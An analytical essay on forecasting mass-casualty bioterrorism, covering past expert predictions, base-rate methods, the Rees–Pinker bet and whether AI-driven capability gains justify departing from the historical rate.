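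The median biological forecast was not especially alarmist. If the five deaths from the anthrax letters don't count as "numerous", 35 years had passed since 1970 without a qualifying attack. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule then gives a 12.5 percent chance of an attack within five years and 22 percent within ten, slightly more than the median expert did. A minority of very high answers raised the averages. Seven experts put the five-year risk between 50 and 59 percent, compared with three in the forties and one in the sixties. Booker and colleagues suspect that many experts chose exactly 50 percent, and some may have meant that they had no idea.

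### The commission's warning for 2013

In December 2008 a nine-member commission created by Congress gave a stronger warning, that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 (Kellerhals 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). The commission, chaired by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, later repeated this forecast and its view that the weapon was more likely to be biological (WMD Commission 2010).

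The wording makes the forecast hard to score. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commission member Henry Sokolski said the government estimate behind it could cover a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". Graham pointed out that the anthrax letters killed five people but cost billions of dollars.

The commission's forecast was far too low if any biological attack counts. The Maryland database averages 0.8 attacks or attempted attacks a year, which by the Poisson formula gives a 98 percent chance of at least one in five years. If only an attack with at least 1,000 deaths counts, the forecast was very high, and no such attack happened by the deadline. Better-than-even odds over five years imply an annual risk of at least 13 percent, while the rule of three gave an upper limit of about 8 percent after 39 years without an attack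 on that scale.

The commission's forecast also applied only if governments failed to act decisively, so a defender can say that they did act decisively and prevented the attack. Nobody can test that reply unless the forecasters defined decisive action in advance.

### Rees, Pinker and COVID-19

The British astronomer Martin Rees predicted more precisely on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment, so the bet did not require a million deaths.

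The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepted Martin Rees's bet in 2017, with $400 for charity at stake. Their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), sets out both sides. Rees had argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be capable of causing a biological disaster. Pinker argued from the record that the odds are against an extreme event that has never happened, and added that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen.

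COVID-19 passed a million casualties, but the bet between Rees and Pinker excluded natural pandemics. The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) said Rees had already won. Rees and Pinker had agreed in January 2021 to wait for better evidence about the origin of the virus.

According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker explains in *Betting men* (2024) that they took this rule from the forecasting website Metaculus because their own terms were too vague. Metaculus' matching question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as No, so Pinker won.

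The bet's rule tested what health agencies would say, not where the virus came from. Metaculus forecasters gave Rees's side a 1 percent chance of winning, but Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 percent. He therefore expected to win the bet even though he thought Rees had probably been right. If doubtful events count as fractions, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, Rees would get credit for 0.6 of an event under Pinker's estimate.

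The dispute has continued since the bet ended. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agency still considered both a laboratory and a natural origin plausible. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reports that the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument. The dispute concerns "bioerror", and Rees's warning about bioterror did not come true on any account of COVID-19's origin that the two men considered.

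### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus also ran a series of questions on bioterrorism. Righetti cites one from 2016 about "a significant bioterror attack by 2020". Nothing in the record for those years fits that description, since every biological attack Binder found after 2011 used a toxin.

Metaculus forecasters gave surprisingly high probabilities to some related events. *Pandemic series* (2016) put the chance of an attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020 at 32 percent. Forecasters gave 29 percent to a terrorist group reportedly obtaining a viable bioweapon sample, 15 percent to a reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States by 2020, and 5 percent to an attack on crops or livestock by the same date. All four questions resolved as No. In *Pandemic series*, the user Anthony also asked about "a devastating bioterror attack by 2025". Forecasters gave it 15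 percent, and no such attack occurred.

Forecasters thought someone was six times as likely to engineer a virus and attack people with it as to attack crops, even though the first should be much harder. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the inconsistency, but a reader could still have noticed it in 2016, before the deadline.

### How much a quiet period tests a forecast

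As the Lugar survey's five-year deadline approached, Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the estimates to be valid. That is too harsh on the biological estimate, because a 20 percent chance of an attack means an 80 percent chance of no attack.

Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of an attack at 20 percent and a rival had put it at 1 percent. A period without an attack is more probable under the rival's forecast, but only by a factor of 0.99/0.80, or 1.24. Someone who trusted both forecasters equally at first should now favour the rival by only 55 to 45. Booker and colleagues did a similar exercise with Lugar's question on nuclear attack, combining the experts' answers with the absence of any attack. The average five-year estimate fell only from 16.4 to 12.8 percent.

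A long run of quiet periods says much more. After 14 separate forecasts of 20 percent and no attacks, the evidence would favour the 1 percent forecaster by about 20 to one. The four Metaculus questions that resolved as No come nowhere near this. If they were independent and the forecasts were right, the chance of four Noes was

0.68 × 0.71 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 39%

The real forecasts also overlap, so the same quiet period counts against all three. Lugar's ten-year question covers all of his five-year period, and the commission's five years fall almost entirely within the same decade.

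The forecasts also share assumptions. Lugar chose experts whose opinions he valued, and none of them thought their country was spending too much on preventing the spread of these weapons. Like Rees and the commission, many of these experts presumably believed that dangerous capabilities were spreading to people who would use them.

To see why this matters, imagine ten forecasters who each consider a different five-year period. Each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that capable and willing terrorists exist. If they do, each period has a 40 percent chance of an attack, and if they don't, the chance is zero. Every forecaster therefore says 20 percent. If the forecasts were independent, the chance of ten quiet periods would be 0.8^10, or 11 percent. But because they all depend on the same assumption, it is

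0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^10 = 50%

Ten quiet periods therefore count only slightly against the forecasters, who at worst repeated one mistake, but are strong evidence against the assumption they shared. The quiet periods should lower the chance that such terrorists existed from 50 percent to 0.6 percent, so an eleventh forecast of 20 percent for the same reason would be hard to defend.

### The tournament's first results

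The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a broader test, because it asked the same people many questions on several subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists bioweapons among their subjects, along with nuclear weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI. No biological attack by a state or non-state actor had reached the tournament's lower threshold of 1,000 deaths since 2022, so zero was the right answer to any question about such attacks whose deadline had passed.

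Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably. The median did not beat the trend-extending rule, but there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

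For mass-casualty biological attacks, a "no change" forecast always predicts zero, and ordinary scoring barely penalizes this. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening, someone who always says zero will average 0.0100, and someone who says 1 percent will average 0.0099. It would take an enormous number of questions to tell the two forecasters apart. Righetti cites JASON's similar point that checking forecasts of rare events against the past reveals little about their accuracy.

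The forecasts were much more clearly wrong on the AI questions. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent, to the progress that occurred on three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

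These four misses all depended on how quickly AI would improve, so they are closer to one large misjudgment than to four separate ones. The forecasts also overestimated progress in some technologies. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024, though the superforecasters were closer to the truth. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

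The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. The accuracy scores therefore don't show whether the superforecasters' lower estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe are better than the experts' higher ones.

Forecasters who stayed close to the historical record have predicted rare attacks well so far. But the superforecasters, who gave the lower estimates of catastrophe from engineered pathogens, also underestimated AI progress the most, and AI is one of the technologies that might make such attacks more common. Anyone who uses their 2022 estimates for later decades may also adopt their expectation of slow AI progress, which had already proved wrong by 2025.

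## When should a change in capability override the historical rate?

A structural break is a change in the process that produces events, after which the old rate no longer applies. Suppose thieves on one street try 100 front doors a year and get into two houses. Then word gets out that a common brand of lock opens with a firm push. Two burglaries a year is now a poor forecast, but 100 attempts a year may still be a good one because the number of thieves has not changed.

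The historical rate of bioterrorism is a guide to the future only to the extent that its causes persist. A forecaster who thinks AI has changed what attackers can do can keep the historical evidence about whatever AI hasn't changed and replace only the rest.

### Which parts of the rate carry over

The rate of severe attacks has three parts:

severe attacks per year = attempts per year × chance of success × chance that a success is severe

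Suppose there is one attempt every two years, 2 percent of attempts lead to a release, and 20 percent of releases grow into an epidemic. The yearly risk is

0.5 × 2% × 20% = 0.2%

If new evidence persuades the forecaster that AI has raised the chance of success to 10 percent, her estimate rises to 1 percent. She has overridden the historical rate of epidemics but still relies on history for the number of attempts.

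| Part | Past evidence | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Plots, attacks and extremist beliefs | Little directly, but more people may try if success looks likelier |
| Chance of success | Failed plots and weapons programmes | Potentially a lot, if lack of knowledge was the obstacle |
| Severity | Natural epidemics | Up if AI helps find worse pathogens, down if it improves vaccines and other defences |

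Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the publication Transformer that there have been so few biological attacks that it is hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier. If something else has kept attacks rare, AI that makes the knowledge easier to get would not change the historical rate.

Evidence on intent can also go out of date for reasons unrelated to technology. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and describes terrorism as coming in waves that geopolitical events help to shape. A forecaster who keeps the old number of attempts therefore assumes that no such wave is coming.

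Severity can also change without AI. In 2025 the US government laid off nearly a quarter of the staff of its health department, which could make any outbreak harder to contain.

### When success looks easier

The number of attempts may depend on the chance of success. If people hear that a lock is faulty, some who had never considered burglary may try the door.

Some evidence suggests that terrorists think this way. Righetti cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of using several aircraft as weapons because of the plan's scale and complexity. Experts he interviewed said that Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible to them.

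In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, expects technology to bring in a different kind of attacker, someone who believes the planet would be better off without humans. Such people would see a small attack as pointless suffering, so they would wait until they thought they could kill everyone. If he is right, even a perfect count of past attempts would not include them.

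This argument's weakness is that an absence of attempts can't count against it. The nearest recent case, the fertility clinic bomber Guy Bartkus, doesn't quite fit because he held a similar belief but was willing to carry out a small attack. COVID-19 showed how much harm a virus can do, but research that Righetti cites suggests it did not make biological weapons more salient to the Islamic State or al-Qaeda. However, those groups are not the ones Kaufman worries about, and a natural pandemic doesn't prove that an amateur could start one.

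The size of this response can matter as much as the direct effect of AI. For science graduates, Righetti combines an elevenfold rise in laboratory success with a doubling of intent. At that pace, intent nearly doubles for each tenfold rise in the chance of success. In the example above, where success rises fivefold, the yearly risk would become:

- 1 percent if the number of attempts stays the same
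- about 1.6 percent if intent responds as in Righetti's model
- 5 percent if attempts rise in proportion to the chance of success

No data rule out any of these. The last is probably too high, since most people would not start an epidemic however easy it became.

### The case for staying near the record

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) went through Ord's arguments one by one and found too little support for such a high estimate.

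Ord argues, in part, that as biotechnology becomes available to more people, the pool is more likely to include someone who wants to destroy humanity. Thorstad replies that this is mostly an argument about motive, and that Ord still has to show that the technology will soon let such a person succeed. Thorstad thinks Ord offers leading questions on this point instead of arguments. He also denies that Aum Shinrikyo, Ord's main example, wanted to destroy humanity, and objects that Ord describes the size of the Soviet weapons programme, with its 9,000 scientists, but not how far it fell short of its aims.

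Steven Byrnes objected in the comments on *Exaggerating the risks* that a programme run with the science of 1985 is a poor guide to one run with the science of 2085. Nobody can have data on amateur biology in 2085, so a lack of data is no evidence that it will be safe. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, thought data could still help, for instance if researchers checked whether laboratory accidents became more common as DNA sequencing got cheaper. Grilo also thought researchers should expect protective measures to improve along with the dangers.

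Byrnes is right that a forecast about future technology can't wait for attacks that use it. His reply removes one reason for a low estimate, but it gives no reason to choose 1 in 30 over 1 in 3,000. Thorstad is less convincing when he says that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. One reader counted the evidence in an earlier part of the series and found two papers with seven authors in total, plus a panel of four.

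Thorstad's criticism is also compatible with considerable risk. As a commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* pointed out, he is mostly writing about existential risk, and AI could help someone kill a large number of people without threatening humanity's survival. If human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths happened at a steady rate of 1.5 percent a year, there would be about 1.5 per century, and about one in 44 of them would have to end civilisation for Ord's figure to hold over that century. Someone could think that share absurdly high and still accept the 1.5 percent annual rate.

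Another argument for staying near the historical rate is that people have expected breaks from it before. The internet spread technical information, DNA synthesis became cheap, and gene editing gave laboratories a powerful new tool. Ord notes that the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007. According to Transformer, more people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago. Yet none of these changes led to a mass-casualty attack by terrorists.

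How much this counts against a new break depends on how much the earlier ones were expected to raise the risk. If they had together raised the yearly risk to 10 percent, the chance of 25 quiet years would be only 8 percent, so anyone who expected that much was probably wrong. But the chance would be 69 percent if they had raised it to 1.5 percent, so the quiet years are very weak evidence against a modest increase.

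The earlier technologies may also have removed some barriers but not others. If an attacker needs information, materials and somebody to explain why an experiment failed, providing the first two may change little. The number of attacks would then stay near zero until the last barrier fell, and a forecaster who had learned from each false alarm that new technology doesn't matter would underestimate the risk just as it rose. This possibility is a reason to check which barriers remain, but it isn't evidence that AI removes the last one. People could have made the same argument about earlier technologies.

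### The case for departing from it

Direct evidence of capability from tests and trials is the best reason to override the historical rate, because it shows what people can do with current tools rather than what they did with older ones. So far, models have outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions, but beginners who used mid-2025 models did not do significantly better in the laboratory than those who worked without them. These results support some increase in the estimated chance of success, especially for people who already have laboratory skills, but they do not yet justify discarding the historical rate for everyone.

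People who want to depart from the record also cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest terrorist attack. The attacks show that a list of past attacks can be a bad guide to the worst possible one, but not that the record was useless. Clauset and Woodard got similar results using only data up to 1998, so a statistician could have estimated a substantial chance of an attack that large before it happened. The power-law pattern they relied on had also persisted through the spread of suicide attacks, the end of many terrorist groups and large changes in international politics.

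Nobody could have predicted the method used on September 11 from the curve of past death tolls. For conventional terrorism that hardly mattered, because death tolls followed much the same pattern for different weapons. We have no such pattern to rely on for epidemics. September 11 is therefore a good argument for considering events larger than any in the record, but a weaker argument for ignoring smaller events.

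### Bergen's argument

Peter Bergen, a journalist who has long covered al-Qaeda, makes a fuller case for a break from the historical rate in the September 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, though most of his article is a history of false alarms. After September 11, senior American officials feared that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction, and the United States invaded Iraq partly for that reason. But over the next two decades terrorists made only crude weapons, which Bergen attributes to high technical barriers.

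Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably lower those barriers. His evidence includes an August 2026 announcement that Stanford scientists had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses. None was a pathogen, and Bergen accepts that such work currently needs special laboratories.

He also argues that terrorists are often well educated. He and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. This shows that some terrorists could make use of technical help. But the sample covers only people behind large, successful attacks, who were probably more capable than most. Engineering was their most popular subject, and all five attacks used bombs or aircraft, so education did not lead these men to biology.

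Bergen argues that the new warnings deserve more trust than the old ones because they come from the leaders of the AI industry and not from politicians. In June 2026, for example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that some AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures.

Warnings from AI executives deserve some weight, because their companies can test models that nobody else has seen, and an executive who says his product could help someone start an epidemic is inviting regulation. But such a warning also advertises how powerful the product is, and rules against dangerous models might hurt smaller rivals more. Politicians in 2002 had privileged information too, and much of it was false. AI executives know far more about models than about terrorists, so their warnings are better evidence about an attempt's chance of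 success than about how many people will try.

Readers can judge the claim about virologists by the quality of the test, without relying on Bergen's argument, because the results came from SecureBio rather than the companies. Officials after September 11 relied on defectors' stories and secret reports that the public could not check. This difference in evidence distinguishes the two periods better than the difference between executives and politicians.

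They also mistook evidence of intent for evidence of ability. Osama bin Laden had met a sympathetic Pakistani nuclear scientist, who showed him a sketch of a bomb, but al-Qaeda was nowhere near building one. A forecaster today could make the opposite mistake and treat a model's test scores as evidence that somebody wants to use the model for an attack.

The anthrax letters contained jihadist slogans and arrived weeks after September 11, so they seemed to show that terrorists had begun using weapons of mass destruction. The FBI eventually blamed an American insider. Anyone who declared a structural break that autumn would have based it on one misread event.

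Bergen ends by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". This is a fair warning against treating a count of zero as a probability of zero. But most unfamiliar disasters are also improbable, so a forecaster still needs a reason to single out AI-enabled biological catastrophe.

### Holding two rates at once

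A forecaster who can't decide whether a break has happened doesn't have to pick a side. She can give each possibility a weight and take the average. Suppose she thinks the yearly risk is 0.3 percent if nothing has changed and 1.5 percent if AI has caused a break, the two medians from the expert survey by Williams and colleagues. At even odds, her forecast is

0.5 × 0.3% + 0.5 × 1.5% = 0.9%

Ten quiet years would barely change it. By the Poisson formula, the odds in favour of a break would be multiplied by

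e^(−0.15) / e^(−0.03) = 0.89

The odds of a break fall by about 11 percent, which lowers her probability of a break from 50 to 47 percent and her forecast from 0.9 to 0.86 percent. One epidemic of this kind would instead raise the probability of a break to about 83 percent and the forecast to 1.3 percent.

She does not have to wait for either. If a new trial finds that beginners with AI do far better in the laboratory, and she thinks that result is four times as likely with a break as without one, her probability of a break rises to 80 percent and her forecast to 1.26 percent. Cancelling the effect of that trial would take about 115 quiet years, so a forecaster who waits to see whether attacks increase will in practice keep the same opinion for life.

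The average is very sensitive to extreme possibilities. If the forecaster also gives a 5 percent chance to a yearly risk of 10 percent, and splits the remaining 95 percent evenly among the other rates, her forecast rises from 0.9 to nearly 1.4 percent. Quiet years are more useful in this case, because ten of them should lower the weight on the extreme rate from 5 to about 2 percent.

### Watching the smaller events

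Attempts are much more common than epidemics, so a change in their number shows up sooner. Suppose the recorded number of serious attempts to obtain a biological weapon has been two a year and rises to four. After four years there should be about 16 attempts instead of eight. Sixteen attempts would favour the higher rate over the lower one by

2^16 × e^(−8) ≈ 22 to one

About four years of data could be enough to detect a doubling of attempts, but it would take about 250 years of counting epidemics to distinguish a rate of 1.5 percent a year from 0.3 percent.

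Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, suggest that the frequency of much less severe attacks may give accurate estimates for large ones. They find it puzzling that death tolls follow such a smooth pattern worldwide when each attack depends so much on chance. Their suggestion concerns terrorism in general. In biology, a rise in ricin plots would be weak evidence about epidemics, so the count should cover the kinds of agent and attacker that the forecast is about.

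Missing cases make a change in the rate slower to detect. If only one attempt in eight becomes public, a doubling from two attempts a year to four appears in the record as a rise from one every four years to one every two, and equally strong evidence of the change takes 32 years to gather instead of four. A change in recording, such as wider police searches of chatbot histories, is worse because it can make the rate of attempts appear to change when it hasn't.

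A count of attempts could also miss the most important change, because the number of attempts would stay level if AI made attackers more successful without creating new ones. To detect that change, researchers would have to record how far each attempt got. In the Maryland data, 20 percent of efforts to get a biological weapon succeeded. If that share doubled to 40 percent, it would typically take about 29 attempts, or some 14 years at two attempts a year, for the evidence to favour the new rate by 20 to one. That is far quicker than waiting for epidemics, but if the agent is contagious, one of the early successes could cause the catastrophe.

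### Giving old data less weight

Economists face the same problem when they forecast from data that may contain a break. The simplest solution is a rolling window, which uses only the most recent observations. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) compares three window lengths in a simulated economy. A window of 40 observations gave erratic estimates, one of 160 gave smooth estimates that lagged well behind real changes, and one of 80 was the least bad. Whatever length they choose, forecasters are assuming that nothing important changed within the window.

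Statisticians can use the data to help choose the window, meaning how many of the latest observations to average. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations and a break halfway through. The average of all 500 lies midway between the old level and the new one, so it is wrong for both. The method compares this average with the average of the latest 250, and drops the older half if the gap is large enough. In simulations with several hundred observations, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) found that using the data to choose the window cut forecast errors by roughly 28 percent or more when there was a break or gradual change, and barely increased them when there was neither.

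Comparing the two halves of the record doesn't work for mass-casualty biological attacks, because neither half contains one. The method would keep the whole record even if the true risk had risen fivefold. The forecaster therefore has to choose the window by argument, and that choice is easy to abuse. If the window starts when ChatGPT appeared, it covers four years without an attack, and Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of one in the next year. The rule gives 2 percent after 50 years without an attack, and a forecaster who prefers a low number can start in 1900 and get 0.8 percent.

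A gentler method steadily reduces the weight of each observation as it ages. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) suggests averaging forecasts that use several rates of reduction, with each observation counting for between 96 and 99 percent as much as the one after it. Applied to years, the ends of that range amount to about 25 and 100 years of data, and with the Jeffreys prior they give yearly risks of 2 and 0.5 percent. A forecaster who tries several rates and reports only one can change the estimate by a factor of four without anyone noticing. Averaging the forecasts, or publishing all of them, makes that harder.

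The same work warns that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose windows or weights, and that short windows failed in the financial crisis because they left out earlier turbulence. A bioterrorism window that starts in 2000 would have a similar flaw. It would cover more modern biology and drop outdated evidence on success, but it would also drop the best evidence on intent, because it would leave out R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo, the two groups in Carus's study that clearly wanted mass death.

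It makes more sense to weight the parts of the historical rate separately. A plot from 1990 would then count heavily in estimating how many people want to attack, and lightly in estimating their chance of success today. Forecasters can abuse this method too, by discounting whichever part gives an unwelcome answer. A forecaster who discounts old evidence should therefore name the cause that has changed and cite a measurement of that change that does not come from the forecast itself.
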